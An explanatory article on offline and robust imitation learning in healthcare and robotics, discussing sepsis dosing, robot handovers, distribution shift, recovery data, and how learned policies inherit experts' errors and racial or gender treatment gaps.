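# Can robust imitation learning be relied on in healthcare and robotics?

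## What does it mean to learn a policy from recorded expert data?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from examples of someone else performing it. The program receives a record of situations and what an expert did in each one, and uses it to build a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. Engineers use imitation because showing a machine what to do is often easier than the alternatives. Writing the rule by hand means specifying an action for every situation that could arise. The other obvious route is to express the goal as a numerical score and let a program search for behaviour that raises it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, explains that this search can exploit a badly designed score, and that the trial and error can be costly or unsafe.

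Offline learning uses only a fixed record of expert data, with no further contact with the environment and no way to question the expert. That suits hospitals and robots that work close to people. In *Towards Offline Imitation Learning*, Agrawal (2026) names healthcare and robotics among the fields where such methods could apply. Robust imitation learning adds a mathematical guarantee that the learned policy will stay close to the expert when conditions change, within limits the designer chooses.

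### A drug dose and a handover

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Intensive-care doctors treat the low blood pressure that often comes with it by giving intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Choosing the doses has become a standard test problem for learned policies. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) use MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. They divide each patient's stay into time steps, which most researchers make four hours long.

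The state is the description of the patient at one step. Sun and Tang start from 33 changing measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and 5 fixed facts about the patient. They compress the history of these into a summary, because measurements from a single time window describe a patient poorly. The action is the pair of fluid and vasopressor doses that the clinicians give next. Each dose has five levels, so there are 25 possible actions. Each step lasts four hours, and the top fluid level means two litres or more in that time. The dynamics are the unknown probabilities of the patient's next state, given the present state and the doses. A demonstration is one patient's sequence of states and doses, up to 80 hours long. The expert is whichever clinicians were treating that patient.

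The same terms apply to a robot arm. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to help a seated person assemble a miniature chair by handing over bolts and screwdrivers at the right moments. The state consists of two camera images, the position and orientation of the arm's hand, and the position of its gripper. (Strictly, this is an observation, because the full state includes the person's intention, which no camera records.) The action is a new target for the hand and gripper. The expert was a second person, who steered the arm by remote control while the first assembled the chair. The training data were 100 such demonstrations, with ten time steps a second. The dynamics include the physics of the arm and screwdriver and the behavior of the human partner, who may reach for the tool, hesitate or turn away.

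Real records are rarely this tidy. Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, studied 78 children on ECMO, a machine that supports patients whose heart or lungs are failing. The researchers represented each hour as a state of 48 values, mainly 23 recorded quantities and the change in each since the previous hour. The hospital's data did not list the clinicians' actions, so the researchers inferred them. If one of four quantities changed within the hour by more than a threshold physicians had set, they counted the change as a decision to raise or lower that quantity. One of the four, the oxygen concentration of the gas supply, is a machine setting. The other three are measurements of the child's blood, such as its oxygen pressure. The thresholds filter out small fluctuations, but a large change in a sick child's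 blood oxygen may not result from a clinician's decision, so a policy trained on these labels may partly copy the course of the illness.

### Copying as prediction

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from recorded expert data. It is a form of supervised learning, which means it fits a predictor to examples paired with correct answers, much as one would train a program to label photographs. Here the examples are states and the correct answers are the expert's actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes a short procedure in which one collects demonstrations, chooses a form for the policy, such as a neural network, and chooses a loss function that measures how far a predicted action lies from the expert's. One then adjusts the policy to make the average loss over the record as small as possible. The method needs neither the dynamics nor a reward, as *Learning Optimal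 and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out, and that accounts for much of its appeal.

Splitting a sequence of decisions into separate examples assumes that the present state contains everything in the patient's history that is relevant to the choice, as Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues state explicitly.

Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, write the general objective in a form equivalent to this:

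$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_D}}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_D(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_D$ is the expert's policy, $\pi$ is the learner's, and $\mathcal{L}$ is some measure of the gap between the two in state $s$. The expert's occupancy, $d^{\pi_D}$, is how often the expert visits each state. A visit at step $t$ has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later visits count less. The objective is to find the policy whose actions differ least from the expert's, on average, over the states the expert visited.

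The record shows which action the expert took, but not the probabilities behind it. For policies that output probabilities, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore defines the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigned to the recorded action. For example, if the policy gave a probability of 0.9 to the dose a doctor chose, the loss is about 0.1. At 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training therefore corrects the policy most strongly in cases where it gave the expert's action a probability near zero.

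Policies that output a single action need a different loss. Squared error favours the mean of the demonstrated actions, and absolute error favours the median. Some people pick up a cup by the handle and others by the rim, and a policy that averages the two may close its gripper on neither. The same problem could occur with doses. If half the doctors in a unit rely mainly on fluids and half on vasopressors, the average is a plan that none of them would have chosen.

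The objective has no term for what happened afterwards. Two patients in the same state who received the same dose at the same step contribute equally to the loss, even if one went home and the other died. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, gives the example of a hypothetical medical community that prescribes statins, which lower cholesterol, based on cholesterol level alone. A perfect imitation would reproduce that habit without taking into account heart attacks or even later cholesterol readings. Weisenthal concludes that imitation cannot solve the treatment problem directly, but does not dismiss it, because departing from standard practice can also be a problem.

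### Adding a reward, or keeping the expert on call

Offline reinforcement learning starts from the same kind of record and adds a reward, a number that scores how well things went. Sun and Tang's study uses both methods. Their behaviour-cloning step finds the recorded states most similar to a patient's present one and uses the clinicians' choices there to estimate how likely each of the 25 actions is. Their reinforcement-learning step adds a reward of +100 if the patient survived and 0 otherwise, and estimates the total reward that each action leads to. It then picks the action with the highest estimate among those the cloned policy rates as likely enough, because the record holds no evidence about doses that nobody gave.

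So offline reinforcement learning can in principle improve on the doctors, whereas copying them would do so only by accident. But its results depend on the reward and on the estimates. If the reward is for survival alone, it is the same for a patient who leaves hospital with failing kidneys as for one who leaves well. Weisenthal describes a compromise that maximises the patient's expected benefit minus $\lambda$ times the distance from what clinicians usually do. Setting $\lambda$ to zero ignores standard practice, and a very large $\lambda$ comes close to pure imitation. Weisenthal acknowledges that it is hard to know how to choose a value in between.

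Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward from the demonstrations and then trains a policy to maximise it. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so this method needs extra assumptions to choose one.

Interactive imitation keeps the expert involved during training. In DAgger, the best-known version, the partly trained policy acts, the expert labels each state it reaches with the correct action, and training starts again on the enlarged dataset. If a robot arm drifts off course during a handover, the policy can learn from these labels how to get back. But this method requires letting a partly trained policy act and keeping the expert available. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues call such active experimentation ethically and practically impossible in a children's intensive-care unit. For safety-critical machines, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) judge in *Distributionally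 Robust Imitation Learning* that an interactive expert or repeated simulator runs are often prohibitively expensive, if they are possible at all.

### Where unfamiliar situations come from

The behaviour-cloning objective covers only states that the expert visited. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters in use. It has three distinct sources.

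One source of mismatch with the demonstrations is the policy itself. For example, a robot arm may stop a centimetre short of where the operator would have stopped. The next camera image is then unlike any in the demonstrations, so the policy's next action is worse. This growth of small mistakes is called compounding error, and it can happen even when the environment has not changed.

The dynamics can also change. Agrawal and colleagues note that in machines, mass, friction and motor response drift over time, and actuators respond late. In intensive care, the same vasopressor dose might raise blood pressure less than it did in the patients on record. Gahlawat and colleagues stress that disturbances and errors in the model of the system produce a shift even when the policy copies the expert perfectly. Robust methods mainly address these changes in dynamics. The designer specifies a set of possible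 dynamics, called an uncertainty set, and trains the policy against the worst of them.

The patients, the sensors or the task can also change. A second hospital admits older people, a new monitor reads slightly high, or a robot arm has to pass a tool it has never held. The physics and physiology may stay the same while the states the policy receives change. A similar mismatch can be present in the recorded data from the start. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) deals with demonstrations that misrepresent how often the expert meets each state, as would happen if a hospital archived its difficult cases more completely than its routine ones.

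The term "covariate shift" has more than one meaning in this area. The textbook uses it mainly for problems caused by a policy's own errors, whereas the work on stationary distributions uses it for a skewed record. A claim that a method handles covariate shift therefore means little unless the reader knows what causes the shift. A shift can also have several causes at once. For example, a new partner at the robot's table looks different in the camera images and responds differently to the arm.

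### Four claims inside "reliable"

Calling an imitation policy reliable means claiming that the expert's behaviour was good enough to copy, that the policy copies it when acting, that the copied behaviour still works when conditions change, and that a person or system notices failures in time. Evidence for any one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

Training does not check whether the expert's actions were good. The "expert" may be a human operator, an existing control program, a historical archive or a mixture of people with different habits. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, used 1,000 demonstrations of people handing objects to other people, so their experts were not operating a robot. The models in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* learned to reproduce what clinicians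 did, instead of diagnoses agreed by a panel of experts. This avoids much of the expense of labelling, but a high score then means only that the model agrees with ordinary practice, whether or not that practice is right. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) similarly argues that the standard measures for sepsis dosing assess imitation and cannot detect whether the doses follow clinical principles.

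Accuracy on recordings also doesn't guarantee good performance in live use. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant*, trained a robot on 565 handovers controlled by a hidden operator. On recordings held back from training, it matched the operator's timing 98 to 99 per cent of the time. In live sessions, an observer rated about 37 per cent of its handovers as bad. The test may have overstated the policy's ability because the researchers had removed some of the waiting from their data, while a working robot spends much of its time waiting and could make a false start at every step. The operator had also used the layout of objects on the desk to decide where to hold things out, but the policy received only the participant's body posture. Its accuracy on location was 74 to 79 per cent even on the recordings.

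Robust methods handle changed dynamics by offering a proved bound on the worst result over an uncertainty set, which is a set of possible dynamics. This does not protect against a miscalibrated monitor. It also does not protect against a poor expert, because the bound limits the distance from the expert. Agrawal's research programme therefore treats changed dynamics and demonstrators of uneven skill as separate problems, with a separate method for each.

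In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) do not assume that the expert is optimal, and they let the policy stop when the demonstrations no longer determine what it should do. Their method keeps several policies that all fit the recorded data, runs one of them, and stops at the first state where another would act differently. It must rarely stop under the original conditions, since a policy that always stopped would be safe but useless. Under new conditions, it must do about as well as the expert until it stops. To choose the comparison policies, the method needs recordings of the expert at work in the new setting, but not the expert's actions. Their example is a self-driving car that pulls over in a blizzard. In intensive care, a patient on vasopressors still needs a dose after the policy stops, so the safety of stopping depends on the handover to a clinician.

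## How much danger does offline learning avoid?

Offline learning removes the danger of experimenting on people during training. The policy's first real decisions can still cause harm, and it has had no chance to learn from its own mistakes before making them. How much this matters depends largely on whether someone can notice a mistake in time and undo it.

### The case for learning from records

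Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error. A program repeatedly acts, observes the result and adjusts its policy, and many of its early actions are bad. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that collecting experience this way is expensive and dangerous in fields such as healthcare. To learn sepsis doses by trial and error, a program would have to give some patients doses that no doctor would choose. Hospitals already hold records of how doctors treated thousands of patients, and a program can train on those records without exposing anyone to a new experiment.

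A further argument is that a policy that stays close to recorded practice should also be safer in use, because it will rarely do anything that people have not already tried. Offline reinforcement learning usually achieves this through pessimism, which means assuming the worst about actions with little data. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the example of a treatment that looks effective in limited data but is unproven or unsafe. A pessimistic algorithm favors a treatment with more evidence.

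Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimism can keep a policy safe even when the reward is wrong. In one test, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. They replaced the true rewards in the training data with zeros, with random numbers, or with the negatives of the true rewards, so that good hopping scored badly. Policies trained on these wrong rewards often hopped better than both the policy that produced the data and a behaviour-cloned copy of it. They also stayed upright for longer.

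The explanation lies in how pessimism scores actions. In one simple algorithm that Li and colleagues used, the estimated value of an action falls by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state. An action recorded 100 times therefore loses a tenth as much as an action recorded once. Each estimate also includes the estimated value of later steps, so the penalty reaches familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar situations. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

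$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le 0$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward in the data, which may be wrong. The cost $c(s,a)$ is 1 if action $a$ never occurs in state $s$ in the data, and 0 otherwise. Since $c$ is never negative, the constraint rules out any step outside the data. The researchers call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

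The safety result for policies that stay within the data requires that the data contain only safe states and that some safe policy can remain among them. For the policy to also perform its task well, either the reward must be correct or the data must have a helpful bias. The hopping data had such a bias because each recording ended when the robot fell, so long recordings tended to be good ones. The recordings of a simulated running robot all had the same length, and policies trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policy that had produced the data.

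Intensive-care records do not fit these conditions well, because they include patients who deteriorated and died. Li and colleagues suggest filtering out unsafe states beforehand, which kept violations low on most of their simulated safety tasks. But a dosing policy trained without the sickest patients would have no evidence about how to treat them. A record's length is also a poor guide, because a short stay may end in recovery or death.

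Behaviour cloning is less sure to provide this protection, because it copies the recorded action in the present state without considering where that action leads. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid containing lava, where each recording stopped if the agent touched the lava. The pessimistic algorithm reached the goal even with wrong rewards, while the cloned policy failed. The researchers note that cloning would keep a policy within the data over the long term only if the recordings were complete, with no interventions or early stops. A patient's transfer to another hospital would break that condition by cutting the record short.

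### The first real decisions

In offline learning, as Levine and colleagues describe it, developers deploy a policy only after they finish training it. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy trained without contact with its environment must still interact with it at test time. So when a dosing policy treats its first patient, nobody has seen the effects of its decisions. Developers can use old records to estimate how well it would have done, but they cannot observe the states that only the new policy would bring about.

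Those states can determine how well the policy performs. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) reports an experiment in which policies trained on fixed data and then kept learning by acting in six simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. In many of the tasks, the further learning brought the policies' actions closer to an expert's in the states they reached themselves, but often did not change their accuracy on recorded states, including those held back from training. Accuracy in the states the policies reached themselves was the best predictor of performance. A policy can therefore learn nearly everything it can from its data and still perform badly in use. No method can rule this out without broader data or assumptions about the structure of the problem.

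The same paper recommends collecting data that cover more states, even if the recorded actions are worse, but Li and colleagues found that diverse data made policies more dependent on a correct reward. Both can hold, because an algorithm with a correct reward can use it to separate good actions from bad in the extra data, while imitation has no reward and would copy both. In a hospital, collecting such data would also mean deliberately giving some patients worse treatment, which offline learning was meant to avoid.

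### Few examples of recovery

Experts rarely make mistakes, so their demonstrations rarely show how to recover from one. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1 per cent sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. Only 3.68 per cent of the recordings contained a recovery, in which the robot returns to an earlier, familiar position and can try again. About 17 per cent contained a correction, in which the robot continues directly from a bad position to complete the step.

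In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how this lack of examples affects a policy. They trained robot policies on 50 successful demonstrations of each of four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes. The robots succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time from a normal start, but failed all 80 attempts when something had already gone wrong at the start. Adding 300 recordings per task of people successfully doing the task by hand left the success rate from these faulty starts at zero. Adding 50 robot demonstrations of recovery raised it to 52.5 per cent.

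Demonstrations of recovery are harder to obtain than ordinary ones. For each one, Ge and colleagues had to set up a failure, check it, steer the robot out of it and reset the equipment. This took little more than a minute with cubes on a table, but setting up a failure with a moving car, or a heavy robot arm beside a person, would itself be dangerous. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) expect experts to avoid risky situations where they can, which leaves the least data on situations where mistakes would be worst.

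Medical records differ because they include emergencies caused by illness and the doctors' responses. But those emergencies arose under doctors' care, and a policy that consistently gave too little fluid might put patients in states that doctors' decisions seldom produce. Recorded failures also help imitation less than they help reinforcement learning. As Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) explain in *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?*, copying teaches a policy only what to do, whereas rewards can also teach it what to avoid.

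### Letting the policy practise

The states missing from offline data are those the policy reaches through its own mistakes. When the dynamics are unknown, the only way to sample these states is to run the policy, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They developed DAgger, in which the expert labels these states, and tested it on two video games, where mistakes posed no physical danger.

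Outside a game, the danger comes from giving a half-trained policy control. In the standard version of DAgger, a weighted coin toss at each step determines whether the expert's action or the policy's is carried out. *DropoutDAgger* (2017) points out that the policy's action may be carried out even when it is highly unsafe. When Kelly and colleagues used DAgger to train a car to weave between obstacles, the expert's share of the actions began at 85 per cent and was multiplied by 0.85 each round, so by the fifth round the policy was choosing more than half of them. SafeDAgger, a variant that *TubeDAgger* (2025) describes, trains a second model to predict whether the policy's action would be close to the expert's, and lets the policy act only when the model predicts that it would. This reduces the risk, but the prediction can be wrong.

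DAgger's benefit also depends on whether the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes. Ross and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's extra cost that contains a factor $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small. If the expert cannot recover, $u$ can grow with the length of the task, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain copying. A driver can usually correct a car that is drifting towards the edge of its lane, but a clinician may not be able to reverse the harm from a large vasopressor overdose.

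In a supervised trial run, the policy acts alone while a person watches, ready to take over. Kelly and colleagues built a version of DAgger that works this way and records the expert's actions only after a takeover. They tested it in a real car, with a safety driver on board and simulated cars as obstacles. Their policy had no collisions and never left the road, whereas a behaviour-cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, though the test was too short to be conclusive. They warn that the method does not suit settings where the expert cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger. Sepsis dosing looks like such a setting, since each decision covers four hours and the harm from a wrong dose may appear only later.

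Hu and colleagues had operators take over a two-armed robot when failure looked imminent, move it back to a familiar position and then complete the step. With 5 hours of training data, including these rescues, the robot hung up a shirt in 78.3 per cent of trials. An earlier system had reached 75 per cent on a similar task with about 89 hours of ordinary demonstrations. Hu and colleagues doubt that a purely offline approach would be effective, because the failures people stage may not resemble those a policy causes. The results of Ge and colleagues do not settle whether it would be, because they tested recovery from the same kinds of staged failure that they had used in training. This form of rescue also relies on going back a step, which is not possible once a drug has entered the bloodstream.

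Simulators let a policy fail without hurting anyone. Kelly and colleagues trained several versions of their driving policy together and tested it in a simulator. The car collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started in positions where the versions disagreed strongly as when it started where they largely agreed. The same test could be dangerous on a real road. But a policy can also learn the simulator's errors. Agrawal and colleagues note that one common technique, which varies properties such as mass and friction during simulated training, needs a highly accurate simulator. Engineers can measure a car's mass and steering, but nobody can measure in advance how a particular septic patient will respond to a vasopressor. Levine and colleagues see the popularity of simulators as a sign of how much offline methods still need to improve, since a policy that could learn well from existing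 data would often not need a simulator.

### Inherited behaviour

In their impact statement, Agrawal and colleagues write that their robust method, which learns entirely from recorded demonstrations, can reduce risky data collection in robotics or healthcare. They also warn that it may "propagate biases or unsafe behaviors" from the expert data, and that its guarantees may fail under changes that are extreme or that the designer did not model. They therefore call for safety audits, drift monitoring and human oversight in real-world use. The dangers they name come from what the policy does after developers have collected the data.

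Li and colleagues see a similar trade-off in offline reinforcement learning. A policy can learn not to harm patients without anyone having to harm patients to provide examples. But its tendency to stay within the data also preserves any racial or gender bias in the data, and assigning new rewards does not easily correct that bias. Suppose the doctors in a record seldom gave one group of patients adequate pain relief. A pessimistic algorithm would then avoid giving those patients adequate relief because the action is unfamiliar.

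## Which of the expert's faults does the learner copy?

An imitation learner that worked perfectly would copy all of the expert's faults, and would commit each one as often as the expert does. This follows from the loss that training minimises. Suppose that, for one kind of patient, a doctor orders the right dose 90 per cent of the time and a wrong one 10 per cent of the time. If a policy gives the right dose a probability of $q$, its average loss is

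$$-0.9\ln q-0.1\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is smallest, at about 0.33, when $q=0.9$. A policy that ordered the right dose 99 per cent of the time would be better for patients, but its loss would be about 0.47, so training would push it back towards the doctor's error rate.

The same is true for any number of possible actions, because the average loss in a state $s$ has two parts:

$$-\sum_a \pi_D(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)=H\big(\pi_D(\cdot\mid s)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_D(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

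$H$ measures how much the expert's choices vary, which training cannot change. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the expert's and is zero only when the two are identical.

When the record comes from several experts, the policy copies their average. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that such a policy can never outperform the best expert if all the experts face the same mix of cases. For example, if three doctors choose correctly 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time and contribute equally to the record, the policy chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time.

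### Slips that cancel out

Programmers use a setting called temperature to control how strongly a policy favors its most probable action. At a temperature of 1, the policy picks each action with the probability it learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues show that a low temperature works like a majority vote among the experts.

A vote removes errors that the experts make independently. Suppose there are two possible doses and each doctor independently picks the right one 70 per cent of the time. A policy that samples from its learned probabilities is also right 70 per cent of the time. A policy that takes the more common choice among 11 recorded decisions for the same kind of patient is right about 92 per cent of the time, and with 101 decisions it is almost always right.

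Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models to predict the next move in games from a public website, leaving out games by players above a chosen rating. The models saw moves and results but no ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The improvement came mainly from a small share of positions, as one would expect if the vote was removing occasional blunders.

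A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. The games in this third dataset also had less varied moves in common positions. Most of these players probably shared the remaining weaknesses. Doctors who trained under the same guidelines may also share weaknesses, in which case a vote among them would gain little.

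Independent errors can cancel out even when every expert is poor. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of a set of invented facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on their writing gave the right answer more than 80 per cent of the time at temperature 0. The wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the right one was usually the most common. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

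A policy can also beat every expert without a vote, if each expert appears in the record mostly on the cases they handle best. Suppose a heart specialist chooses correctly for 90 per cent of heart patients and 50 per cent of kidney patients, and a kidney specialist does the reverse. On an even mix of patients, each is right 70 per cent of the time. If each treats 80 per cent of the patients in their own field, a policy that copies the combined record is right 82 per cent of the time. Abreu and colleagues show that, with two experts, this happens only if the better expert for a given case is, on the whole, the one who appears more often in the record of such cases. Referral to specialists helps create that pattern. A hospital where junior doctors cover the nights, when many of the sickest patients arrive, could have the opposite pattern.

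### Habits that stay

Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share the same misconceptions about a subject. In the dosing example, suppose most doctors wrongly believe that older patients cannot tolerate the higher dose, and 70 per cent of them choose the lower dose for an older patient who needs the higher one. A policy that samples from its learned probabilities is right 30 per cent of the time. A vote among 11 decisions is right about 8 per cent of the time, and a vote among 101 almost never, so the method that removed independent slips makes this shared error more frequent.

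More data does not help, because the policy only learns the doctors' wrong habit more precisely. The typical error in its estimate of how often doctors choose the higher dose falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 recorded decisions to about half a point with 10,000.

The same split between random and shared error applies to a robot policy that outputs a single position. Suppose an arm should stop at a distance $a^*$ from a person's hand. Each human operator stops at that distance plus a shared bias $b$ and a personal random error $\varepsilon_i$. A policy trained with squared error learns the average of $n$ demonstrations:

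$$\bar a=a^*+b+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i$$

If the random errors are typically 3 centimetres, averaging 100 demonstrations reduces them to about 0.3 centimetres. But if the camera view leads every operator to stop 5 centimetres too close, the policy will too.

Voting, a seemingly technical setting, can remove or widen differences in treatment between groups of patients. Suppose doctors give pain relief to 80 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of another, though everyone in both groups needs it. A policy that samples from the doctors' actions keeps the 10-point gap, while a policy that votes, always taking the most likely action, treats everyone. If the doctors' rates were 60 and 40 per cent, the voting policy would treat everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

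The frequency of each choice in the record does not show whether a vote will help or harm. A rare choice may be a mistake, or it may come from the one doctor who was right, perhaps because of something the record leaves out.

### A treatment gap that survives hiding race

Hiding a patient's group from the policy might keep it from copying a gap between groups. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested this for race in nursing notes. It used about 669,000 notes on 28,032 patients at a Boston hospital (from MIMIC-III) and about 3.6 million notes on 29,807 patients at a New York hospital. All the patients had described themselves as Black or White. The researchers deleted words that named a patient's race, and from the New York notes they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that could indicate it.

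The best model trained to predict each patient's race from the remaining text reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. AUC here is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient. Guessing would give 0.5.

Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, which are more common among Black patients. Other clues are harder to justify. Words such as "reddened" and "bruising" predicted that a patient was White, although nurses should record these signs for everyone. Adam and colleagues suspect that staff may be missing them on darker skin. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64 per cent of White patients and 50 per cent of Black patients. Phrases such as "very difficult" and "very demanding" were more frequent in notes about Black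 patients. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73, so a longer list of banned words would not have solved the problem.

Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the Boston notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54 per cent of the time. The physicians described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. Those who said they had "some idea" were right only 40 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that a doctor supervising a model might not notice that it was relying on race.

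This result does not show that models outperform doctors on the same notes. The researchers chose four notes that a model had classified correctly, four that it had got wrong and two on which it was unsure, so the model itself would have scored about 50 per cent. The best model had also read all the notes from a patient's stay, whereas the physicians judged individual notes. The conclusion about supervision depends only on the weaker finding that doctors cannot identify a patient's race from a redacted note, which the experiment supports.

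The last experiment tested whether a policy would copy a racial gap in treatment from such notes. Adam and colleagues took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from the Boston data and randomly assigned half of them a condition that called for treatment. The notes were real, but the researchers generated synthetic treatment decisions with a racial bias. In one version, 80 per cent of eligible White patients received the treatment, compared with 70 per cent of eligible Black patients. A model then learned to predict the treatment from the redacted notes and whether the patient had the condition.

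Across 100 simulations, a 10-point treatment gap in the training data produced an average gap of 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap produced an average of nearly 10 points. Adam and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because the model could not infer race perfectly. The recommendation gap would also be smaller if it was calculated over all patients instead of only the eligible half. In real records, a biased decision may also depend on income, language or the doctor on duty, so the model's gap could be larger or smaller than a third of the doctors' gap. The simulation still shows that deleting race from the input is not enough to stop a model from learning a racial gap.

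### Faults in real decisions

Gaps like the simulated one exist in practice. Adam and colleagues cite research that found Black patients with acute pain in emergency departments were about 30 per cent less likely than White patients to be prescribed pain relief. They list similar differences in heart care, kidney dialysis and cancer treatment.

In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) propose using imitation learning to find differences in how doctors treat different groups of patients. They train a policy on the sepsis treatment of one group, apply it to another group and compare its choices with what the doctors did. For example, a policy trained on men's treatment estimates how the same doctors would have treated women if they had treated them like men. The researchers apply the method to 9,306 intensive-care stays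 in Boston and to 54,594 patients from a network of 12 hospitals in New England. They cite earlier research showing that severely ill women were less likely than men to receive life support such as mechanical ventilation, which is one reason to look for a gap between the sexes.

A difference found in this way could arise because women and men with sepsis need different care, or because the policy is less accurate for patients unlike those it learned from. The comparison also cannot show which group received the better treatment or detect a mistake that doctors make with everyone.

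In robotics and driving, the faults are often risks that people take to save time. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) notes that driving data contain fast, risky manoeuvres alongside careful ones. In its experiment, an operator steered a wheeled robot around two obstacles and recorded ten aggressive runs and ten cautious ones. The aggressive runs were deliberate, so they do not show how often people drive this way by habit. A policy cloned from them spent 6.4 per cent of its time too close to an obstacle, even after a filter had removed actions unlike those in the cautious runs. It reached the goal without a collision in six of ten trials.

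A policy cloned only from the cautious runs was still too close 3.8 per cent of the time and took more than twice as long to arrive. Its demonstrations were safe, so these violations must have come from imperfect copying.

### What it takes to remove a shared fault

If most of the experts share a fault, the learner cannot identify it from the record alone, so every remedy needs outside information. That information also determines which faults the remedy will miss.

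One approach is to collect a small set of demonstrations that someone has checked and give more weight to the parts of the main record that resemble that set. Karpoora Sundara Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, train a classifier to tell the trusted demonstrations from the rest. If the classifier gives a demonstration a probability $d$ of coming from the trusted set, its weight in the cloning loss is $d/(1-d)$, limited to between 0.001 and 2. A demonstration with $d=0.5$ has a weight of 1, and one with $d=0.2$ has a weight of 0.25.

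The cap of 2 on the weights limits the method's guarantee to records that are at most half corrupt. If a share $\alpha$ of the record is corrupt, clean demonstrations may need a weight of up to $1/(1-\alpha)$ to compensate. The researchers prove a bound on the error that does not depend on how much of the record is corrupt, but only if the cap is at least that large. A record that was 80 per cent corrupt would need a cap of 5.

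The tests used simulated walking and running robots, with artificial corruption such as random noise added to actions. In one task, the researchers added noise to the actions in every demonstration, and their method still scored above 10,000, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary cloning. The weighting cannot fully explain that result, because there were no clean demonstrations to favour.

Human habits are harder to filter out than random noise. Suppose the mistaken belief about older patients is reflected in 70 per cent of the decisions in both the main record and the trusted set, because the same doctors produced both. The classifier then can't use the habit to tell the two sets apart, so the weights don't correct it. A trusted set can remove a shared habit only if someone has checked whether the decisions were right, not just whether the data were intact. In medicine that probably means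 paying specialists to review cases, and they may hold the same belief.

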